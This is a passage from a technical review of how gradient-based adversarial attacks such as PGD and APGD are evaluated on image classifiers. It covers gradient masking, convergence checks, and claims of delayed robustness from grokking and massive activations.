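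To speed up the attack, they looked at which random starts succeeded. From these points, the loss and the gradient grew more with each step, which suggested starting where the loss curves sharply. The Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature, but it is expensive to compute. They estimated its effect from two gradients:

H·d ≈ [∇L(x + δd) − ∇L(x)] / δ

Here d is a random direction of length 1 and δ is a small distance. Multiplying d by H stretches it most along the direction of strongest curvature, so the result is more closely aligned with that direction. The attack rescales the result to the length of the budget and starts PGD from that point. A second method, based on the BFGS optimisation algorithm, uses the same two gradients to approximate the inverse of the Hessian, then multiplies the gradient by this approximation to get a starting direction.

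Each method uses two of its five gradient computations to choose the start and the other three for PGD. The network with excessive weight decay kept 4.82% of its labels under the first method and 3.60% under the second, compared with 7.11% under ordinary PGD with the same total. Both starts made the attack more efficient, but 100 ordinary iterations still did far better. The BFGS method also needs much more memory, because it builds a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix for a CIFAR-10 image.

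The same effect may explain why pruning with weight decay seemed to improve robustness under ordinary PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan suggest that the retraining after each round of pruning, about 100 extra epochs in all, acted like excessive weight decay. They don't explain why strong weight decay slows the attack.

### Logit pairing and local peaks

A jagged loss surface causes more trouble, because an attack can get stuck at a local peak however many iterations it runs. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found such surfaces in networks trained with two defences. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both discourage large margins, so overconfidence probably doesn't explain why the attacks failed.

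The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 MNIST images. Pixels run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 76.5.

| Training | Clean | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

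The default attack's 40 steps add up to 102, which is more than the budget but less than the 153 that a random start may require, so short steps may have contributed to its failure. The second attack changes both the number and the size of the steps, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Restarts then removed most of the remaining accuracy of the two defences that take little compute, but this required up to two million gradient computations per image. Even the adversarially trained network lost 4.7 points to restarts.

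On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16, a network trained with logit squeezing had an accuracy of 27.0% against an attack with 10 steps of size 2. Its accuracy fell to 7.0% against 400 steps of size 4, and to 1.7% when the longer attack was run from 100 starting points. An ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 83.0% had an accuracy of 0% against all three attacks.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions and saw many local maxima around images in the networks trained with the low-compute defences. They also recorded the final loss from 10,000 starts on individual images. In a ten-class task, a loss above −log 0.1, or about 2.3, guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one other class must have a higher one. For some images only a few starts reached that level, so a single run would probably have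 made them look robust.

### How APGD adapts its step

Large steps help an attack leave a poor local peak, while small ones help it climb a good one. APGD moves from large to small according to its progress. As *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes, it begins with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. It then considers halving the step at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. It halves the step if either condition holds:

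1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each update also uses momentum, adding 75% of the newly proposed move to 25% of the previous one. None of this helps if the gradient is exactly zero from the start.

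The second condition guards against cycles. Fixed-step PGD without momentum computes the same gradient whenever it returns to the same image, so after one repeat it repeats the same loop forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* shows a CIFAR-10 example in which PGD began alternating between two images after 845 iterations. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running all 1,000 iterations, and on some networks it skipped more than 95% of them.

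The two papers differ on which attack is stronger. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks, using the cross-entropy loss. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks, but average robust accuracy under APGD was only 0.84 points lower than under the strongest single version. Most of the other 11 networks had masked gradients, and on those a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

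The later study tested seven CIFAR networks and found that fixed-step PGD was stronger than APGD by 7 to 11 points on four of them and within about a point on the other three. It gave PGD one run of up to 500 iterations and APGD five runs of 100. Longer runs can't explain all of the gap. On one of the four networks, PGD typically entered a cycle after about 40 iterations on images it failed to fool, yet the network's robust accuracy was 59.1% under PGD and 70.1% under APGD. A difference this large may come from how the researchers ran APGD rather than from its step rule.

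### Judging whether an attack has converged

Evaluators usually plot robust accuracy against the number of iterations to check whether an attack needs more. If the curve is still falling at the end, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. If it has flattened, the evaluator can double the iterations, try several step sizes and add restarts. The result is more credible if all three changes barely affect accuracy.

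A flat curve alone proves little. If the gradient is zero, the curve is flat from the first step, at or near clean accuracy. The curve is also flat when PGD is caught in a cycle or stuck on a local peak, although in the second case restarts may lower it. In runs from random starts, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few steps, and runs on the same image ended at similar losses. Under logit pairing, however, final losses varied widely, which suggests that one run isn't enough.

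APGD needs a separate run for each point on the curve because its checkpoints depend on the planned number of iterations. A run planned for 1,000 iterations keeps its large steps for longer than one planned for 100, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Its first 100 iterations are therefore a poor substitute for a complete 100-iteration run.

Average accuracy can also hide individual images on which the attack was still making progress. Pintor and colleagues count the attack on an image as unfinished if the best loss found so far changed over the last ten steps by at least 1% of its full range during the attack. They cite two earlier defence evaluations, one that used only seven PGD steps and one that used only ten.

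*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes another measure for individual images, called FOSC. It estimates how much the loss could still rise within the budget if the loss were a straight line with the current gradient. For an L-infinity budget and a current image x′ this is

FOSC = ε‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇L(x′)

ignoring the limits on pixel values. A value of zero means that no small allowed move would raise the loss, to a first approximation. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, and it is tiny whenever the classifier is very confident. For the two-class example with c = 10 and a budget of 0.05, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at the original image, before the attack has taken a single step. An evaluator should rule out a vanishing gradient before reading a low value as convergence.

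### Does the attack's path predict robustness?

Some researchers measure robustness by the number of steps an attack needs. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates an image's distance to the decision boundary from the smallest number of PGD steps that fools the network. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that this number depends heavily on the attack's path. In one example, PGD got stuck for all 50 steps, so the image counted as robust.

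In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded whole attack paths on a small network with two convolutional layers and about 50,000 parameters. Durgule trained the network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, once normally and twice adversarially. The attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The table gives percentage accuracy under the worst of three random starts for each image.

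| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

To study the attack paths, Durgule used one random start on each of 3,000 correctly labelled images per network, and measured the loss at each step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients and the first step at which the label changed.

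The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses only 0.052 apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reveal robustness, because the networks' robust accuracies differ by almost 60 points at a budget of 0.2. But the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves.

The evidence on gradient direction is stronger. At the first step, successive gradients had an average similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the network trained at 0.2, though the two networks were about equally robust at the attack's budget. A steady gradient direction is therefore a poor indicator of robustness.

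The timing of failures separated the networks best. The ordinary network typically failed at the first update. The network trained at 0.1 failed at many different steps, and the one trained at 0.2 still classified most images correctly at the end of the attack. Failure timing agrees with robust accuracy partly by definition, because robust accuracy counts the images that never fail.

### Is accuracy the cause?

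None of these experiments isolates accuracy as the cause of slower attacks. Lee and Chandrakasan come closest, because their unregularised network and their network with excessive weight decay had nearly the same clean accuracy (91.65% and 91.52%). Something other than accuracy must therefore explain the difference between them after five iterations. A third network, with ordinary weight decay, was the most accurate at 93.64%. Under PGD with nine gradient computations and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, it kept 0.02% of its labels, the same as the unregularised network, while the network with excessive weight decay kept 1.85%.

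In the logit pairing and Fashion-MNIST experiments, the most accurate network was the easiest to fool. But it was also the only one without a defence, so the comparison is better evidence about training methods than about accuracy.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports step counts that can be compared across defended networks. Its table covers only the images that PGD fooled with a step size of one quarter of the perturbation budget.

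| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.11 | 3.84 | 3 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.19 | 3.58 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 77.48 | 3.61 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-ConvStem | 76.12 | 3.66 | 3 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 72.54 | 3.88 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving-EDM | 85.21 | 7.96 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving-TRADES | 80.18 | 7.54 | 3 |
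| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 75.22 | 2.95 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 70.76 | 3.23 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 91.73 | 4.52 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon 2019 | 89.69 | 4.77 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 (DDPM) | 83.53 | 3.18 | 3 |

On ImageNet, accuracy varies by almost nine points but the mean number of steps hardly changes, and the least accurate network has the highest mean. On CIFAR-100, the two most accurate networks have much higher means but no higher medians, so a few images that took very many steps must account for the difference. Both networks also use the same defence, which could have slowed the attack.

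To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers would need networks of the same design that differ in clean accuracy but have similar logit margins and minimum perturbations. They could then count the steps that the same attack needs on each network.

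## Does training past full accuracy make a classifier robust?

Following one network through its training keeps the design and data fixed while accuracy and confidence change. In two studies that did this, the networks became easier to fool late in training in one and much harder to fool in the other.

### Two opposite results

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels. They trained networks with eight convolutional layers on these images and measured how well the networks withstood PGD attacks during training. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level.

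On the largest images, test error fell throughout training, but the cross-entropy loss on test images rose from about epoch 40, and the error rate under PGD followed a similar curve. Stopping training at the lowest test loss reduced accuracy slightly but made the networks much less vulnerable. After about 50 epochs, the average input gradient kept shrinking on training images but grew on test images, so measuring it only on the training set would have missed the growth.

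PGD changed more labels late in training, and each successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. Vanishing gradients can't explain the increase, since they would have made the attack fail more often. The rising test loss alone doesn't show that the decision boundary moved closer to the images, because larger logits raise the loss on misclassified images without changing any label.

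In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report that robust accuracy rose long after clean accuracy had levelled off. They call this delayed robustness. The idea builds on grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data.

The simplest example is a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps. It began to resist PGD on test images after about 10,000 steps, as did a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. By 200,000 steps the ResNet's robust accuracy almost equalled its clean accuracy. The same pattern appeared in other image classifiers and in a small language model, where the attack changed the vectors that represent the model's text.

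| | Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Humayun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, enlarged | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and others |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | No |
| L-infinity budget | 0.0008 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Robust accuracy late in training | Falls | Rises |

### Could the attack have failed?

It is hard to believe that an undefended ResNet-18 loses almost no accuracy under PGD. Even the defended CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's VanillaBench lose an average of 34 points of accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, close to the smallest budget that Humayun and colleagues used.

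Their attack used steps of 0.0156, with 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.156, so on those other datasets the attack couldn't fully use the two largest budgets, 0.16 and 0.20. This may inflate the scores at those budgets, but it doesn't explain why the scores rose during training, because the attack stayed the same throughout.

The attack's loss function matters more, and Humayun and colleagues don't state which one they used. If it was cross-entropy, the classifier's growing confidence would have weakened the attack as training continued, which could produce the pattern they saw. Squared error has a different flaw. It is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs z and the one-hot label u, and its gradient with respect to the input is 2Jᵀ(z − u), where J is the Jacobian of z. If the correct class's output is 1.02 and its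 target is 1, that term of the gradient makes the attack push the output even higher.

Longer training can defeat a weak attack. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, longer training made an undefended ResNet-18 look more robust under FGSM, but PGD still fooled the network on every image. Gradient masking can also appear suddenly. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes adversarially trained networks in which FOSC, the measure of whether an attack has converged, changed sharply within one epoch while accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed almost the same.

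Humayun and colleagues have some evidence against gradient masking. In one experiment they also ran AutoAttack, which includes the DLR loss and a gradient-free attack, and robustness still rose during delayed generalisation. Most of their results, however, come from PGD alone.

### Linear regions and local complexity

Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by the way a network divides up the space of possible images. A ReLU unit is active when its input, w·x + b, is positive. As long as no unit in the network switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the pixels:

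z = Ax + c

Here A is a table of slopes and c is a list of constants. A linear region is the set of images that share the same pattern of active units. When an image crosses into a neighbouring region, one unit switches on or off, and A and c change.

Counting every region near an image would take too long, so the team estimates the number with a measure called local complexity:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another.
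2. Move a distance r from the image both ways along each direction, which gives 50 nearby points. The usual r is 0.005.
3. Pass all the points through the network. At each layer, count the units that are active for some points and inactive for others.
4. Add up the counts over the layers.

Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, then rose until the network fitted its training data. It later fell again, and robust accuracy rose during or after this second fall. Complexity also fell around randomly chosen points, so the boundaries between regions must have gathered elsewhere.

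Humayun and colleagues computed the exact linear regions on two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In one MNIST network, two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two equal-sized squares farther away contained about 32,000 and 33,000. They call the movement of regions towards the decision boundary "region migration" and argue that it leaves each image in a large linear region, where the network responds smoothly to small changes.

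A large linear region doesn't make an image safe, though. A linear classifier has only one region and no local complexity at all, yet FGSM easily fooled the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues tested. What matters is how far the image is from a tie between two logits. Inside a linear region, the L-infinity distance to a tie with class i is

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − zᵢ)‖₁

provided that the tie lies in the same region. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. Comparing it before and after region migration would therefore show whether the boundary had really moved, at least for images whose linear regions are large enough.

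The usual radius is also tiny compared with the distance an attack can move an image. An L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows an MNIST image to move an L2 distance of 0.84, or 168 times the radius of 0.005. Humayun and colleagues saw similar trends at larger radii, but low complexity close to an image is weak evidence about the rest of the region an attack can search. They also found that slopes were steepest near the decision boundary. A network that is flat around an image can still be easy to fool if it is steep farther away.

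Noise experiments support the idea that networks become flatter around their training images. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) added random noise to training inputs and found that its effect on the outputs shrank after training accuracy reached 100%. On MNIST they trained with squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets, so a change in the outputs' scale can't fully explain the shrinkage. But the measurements cover only training inputs, and Sutton and colleagues showed that resistance to random noise is a poor predictor of resistance to attacks.

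### Larger logits and wider margins

Humayun and colleagues describe how the network changes through region migration, but they do not establish why this happens so late. Separate theoretical work shows how longer training can make a classifier both more robust and harder to attack with gradients.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate without error. To simplify the notation, they flipped the sign of every input from the second class, so that a positive w·x always means a correct label. The loss for one input is then log(1 + exp(−w·x)). Once all the labels are correct, making w longer keeps lowering the loss, so the weights grow without limit. After t steps of gradient descent they are

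w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, and ŵ is the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every training input xₙ

Many boundaries can label all the training data correctly. The direction of ŵ gives the maximum-margin boundary, which is the one farthest in L2 distance from its nearest training input. Continued training slowly moves the classifier towards this boundary, which makes it more robust because it takes a larger perturbation to push the nearest training input across.

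The nearest inputs satisfy ŵ·x = 1, so their logit margin is about log t and their loss is roughly 1/t. The length of their input gradient is proportional to (log t)/t. The gap between the boundary's distance from the nearest input and the largest possible distance shrinks only as 1/log t. The table uses these rates, with the gradient length and the gap each scaled to 1 at 100 steps.

| Steps | Logit margin | Length of input gradient | Remaining difference in distance |
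|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0003 | 0.33 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.000004 | 0.25 |

The gradient shrinks 250,000-fold while three quarters of the remaining difference disappears. If the boundary was already close to the best position after 100 steps, the classifier barely becomes more robust. By the last row, the margin is also so large that 32-bit arithmetic loses part of the gradient.

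The theorem also explains how test loss can rise while test accuracy improves, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes, so each one adds more to the test loss. But the guarantee about distance from the decision boundary covers only the training data, so a new image can still lie close to the boundary.

The result also depends on the norm and the optimiser. For an L-infinity attack, the distance to a linear boundary is w·x divided by the L1 norm of the weights, and gradient descent doesn't maximise that ratio. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, does favour it. They also warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different boundary. Humayun and colleagues used both Adam and L-infinity attacks, so the theorem doesn't cover their experiments.

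Lyu and Li extended the theory to some deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights θ by a positive constant c multiplies its logits by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x)

In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2^L (16 for a four-layer network) without moving the decision boundary. Dividing the smallest logit margin on the training data by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights, removes this effect. The result is the normalised margin, which gradient descent continues to increase after training accuracy reaches 100%.

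In a linear classifier, the normalised margin is the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. In a deep network, it gives only a lower bound on that distance, because the size of the weights limits how fast the logits can change with the image. A higher bound makes robustness more plausible, but the actual distance may be far above the bound and needn't rise with it.

### When the training signal disappears

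Growing logits can stop training as well as attacks. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks without weight decay, mainly on addition modulo 113, where sums start again from zero at 113. After the networks had fitted their training data, the weight updates lined up closely with the direction that only enlarges the logits, with a cosine similarity that reached 0.9 in the output layers.

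Eventually the computed softmax gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse. The loss is then zero, and the correct class no longer contributes to the weight update. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began. The softmax collapsed later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, and test accuracy rose for longer. Deliberately setting the correct class's gradient to zero stopped the improvement in much the same way.

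The error signal p − u drives both the weight updates and the input gradient. When rounding removes the correct class's term on a training image, training on that image largely stops widening the margin, and the gradient used to attack it loses the same term. Real gains in robustness may therefore slow or stop at about the point where masking begins. This is an inference from the results of Prieto and colleagues, who measured test accuracy rather than robustness to attacks.

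They also tried two remedies. One replaces the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which delays rounding errors. The other removes the part of each weight update that points along the current weights, so that training can't lower the loss just by scaling them up. Both produced high test accuracy without weight decay. Applying the second remedy to an image classifier and repeating the PGD tests would help distinguish delayed robustness from the effects of growing logits.

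Training with squared error keeps logits from growing without limit, because an output above its target raises the loss. Humayun and colleagues probably used squared error for their MNIST networks. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used squared error for MNIST and cross-entropy for their other networks, and they report that they were following the earlier set-up. Humayun and colleagues also applied weight decay on MNIST but not elsewhere. Runaway logits are therefore an unlikely cause of the MNIST result. They are a much more plausible cause of the ResNet-18 result, because that network probably had a cross-entropy loss and trained for 200,000 steps without weight decay.

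### A test with AutoAttack

Fahradyan and colleagues also come closest to a replication. They studied massive activations, a few values inside a network that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. As training continued, these values grew, local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose. The pattern appeared in a small MNIST network with skip connections, a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, two vision transformers and several language models.

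The robust accuracy figures come from a shortened version of AutoAttack. It used three gradient-based attacks, each with 10 steps and five restarts: APGD with cross-entropy loss, APGD with DLR loss, and FAB. The image classifiers also faced 2,000 queries of the gradient-free Square attack. The table gives the L-infinity budgets. For the language models, the attack changed the vectors that represent the text, so their budgets aren't comparable with those for images.

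| Network and data | Budget | Square attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.03 | Yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| ViT Small, Imagenette | 0.0025 | Yes |
| GPT, Shakespeare | 0.01 | No |
| Pythia 160M, The Pile | 0.001 | No |

Fahradyan and colleagues conclude that the gains aren't due to gradient masking. For the image classifiers, AutoAttack rules out the simplest form of masking. Its DLR loss doesn't depend on the size of the logits, so growing confidence alone shouldn't stop the attack. Ten steps are few compared with the usual 100, but the loss is probably nearly linear over such small distances, and APGD's first step can cross the whole perturbation budget.

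The evidence is weaker for the language models, which were tested only with gradient attacks. Their results could therefore reflect the kind of gradient masking that Boytsov and colleagues produced, which stopped APGD and FAB but not Square, a gradient-free attack. The language models' robust accuracy may also have risen partly because they were still learning to predict text, since a prediction can stay correct under attack only if it was correct before.

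The ResNet-18 test also uses a budget of only 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level and a twelfth of the smallest budget in the earlier study. Its results therefore support a small late gain in robustness, but not the claim that the network's robust accuracy nearly reaches its clean accuracy at budgets of 0.03 or more. The MNIST test is more directly comparable because it uses a budget of 0.03, though that is small for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked networks at 0.3.

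### Removing the massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations cause region migration. The distance from a hidden representation x to the point where a ReLU unit switches is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A very large entry in x can make w·x large for every unit, which keeps all the units far from switching. The team proves that this works if the entry is large enough compared with the others and every unit gives it enough weight. These conditions are demanding, since for a unit with 200 inputs and weights of equal size, the proof applies only if the large entry is more than 14 times the length of the rest of the vector. The proof also covers only whether units switch, not whether the label stays the same.

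To test the idea, the team set the largest activations to zero in three trained networks and compared this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. The table lists clean accuracy and consistency as percentages. Consistency is the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
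| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

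Zeroing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered consistency in all three networks, as the team expected. But it also sharply reduced clean accuracy, by 37.5 points in the GPT. Measuring consistency instead of robust accuracy avoids counting the lost correct predictions twice, but a damaged network may also make less confident predictions and have labels that are easier to change.

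The random control doesn't solve this problem, because zeroing an ordinary activation barely changes the representation, while zeroing one that is orders of magnitude larger changes it drastically. A fairer control would disturb the other activations until clean accuracy fell by the same amount, then compare consistency. The experiment shows that the networks depend on their massive activations, but it can't separate the effect of region migration from general damage.

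Even the intact networks were far from robust. If this attack on the ViT Tiny used the main experiment's budget of 0.0025, changes of less than one brightness level altered 60% of the network's predictions.

### Batch normalisation

Some conditions that make delayed robustness appear sooner also enlarge logits. Humayun and colleagues saw delayed robustness earlier in wider and deeper networks, with larger batches, and with more correctly labelled data. They saw it later with more randomly labelled data and when they raised weight decay from 0 to 1 on MNIST. Similarly, Lee and Chandrakasan found more masking in wide networks and less with weight decay.

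The explanation based on logits doesn't account for the effect of batch normalisation. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network and a ResNet-18, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Lee and Chandrakasan had found that batch normalisation increased masking in a small CIFAR-10 network, so masking alone should have produced at least as much apparent robustness with batch normalisation as without it. Humayun and colleagues cite a theoretical result that batch normalisation moves the places where units switch closer to the training data, which counteracts region migration. Layer normalisation, which transformers use instead, didn't prevent delayed robustness in Fahradyan and colleagues' tests.

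Batch normalisation might also explain why the two original studies disagree, since all the networks that grew more vulnerable used it. Training length is a less likely explanation. With batches of 64 images, 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 are about 13 epochs, so delayed robustness would have begun well before epoch 40, when the other networks started growing more vulnerable. Researchers could test the batch normalisation explanation by training the same network with and without it and attacking both versions at budgets from 0.0008 to 0.03. Standard ResNets include batch normalisation, so delayed robustness may not occur in them even if it is real in the modified versions.
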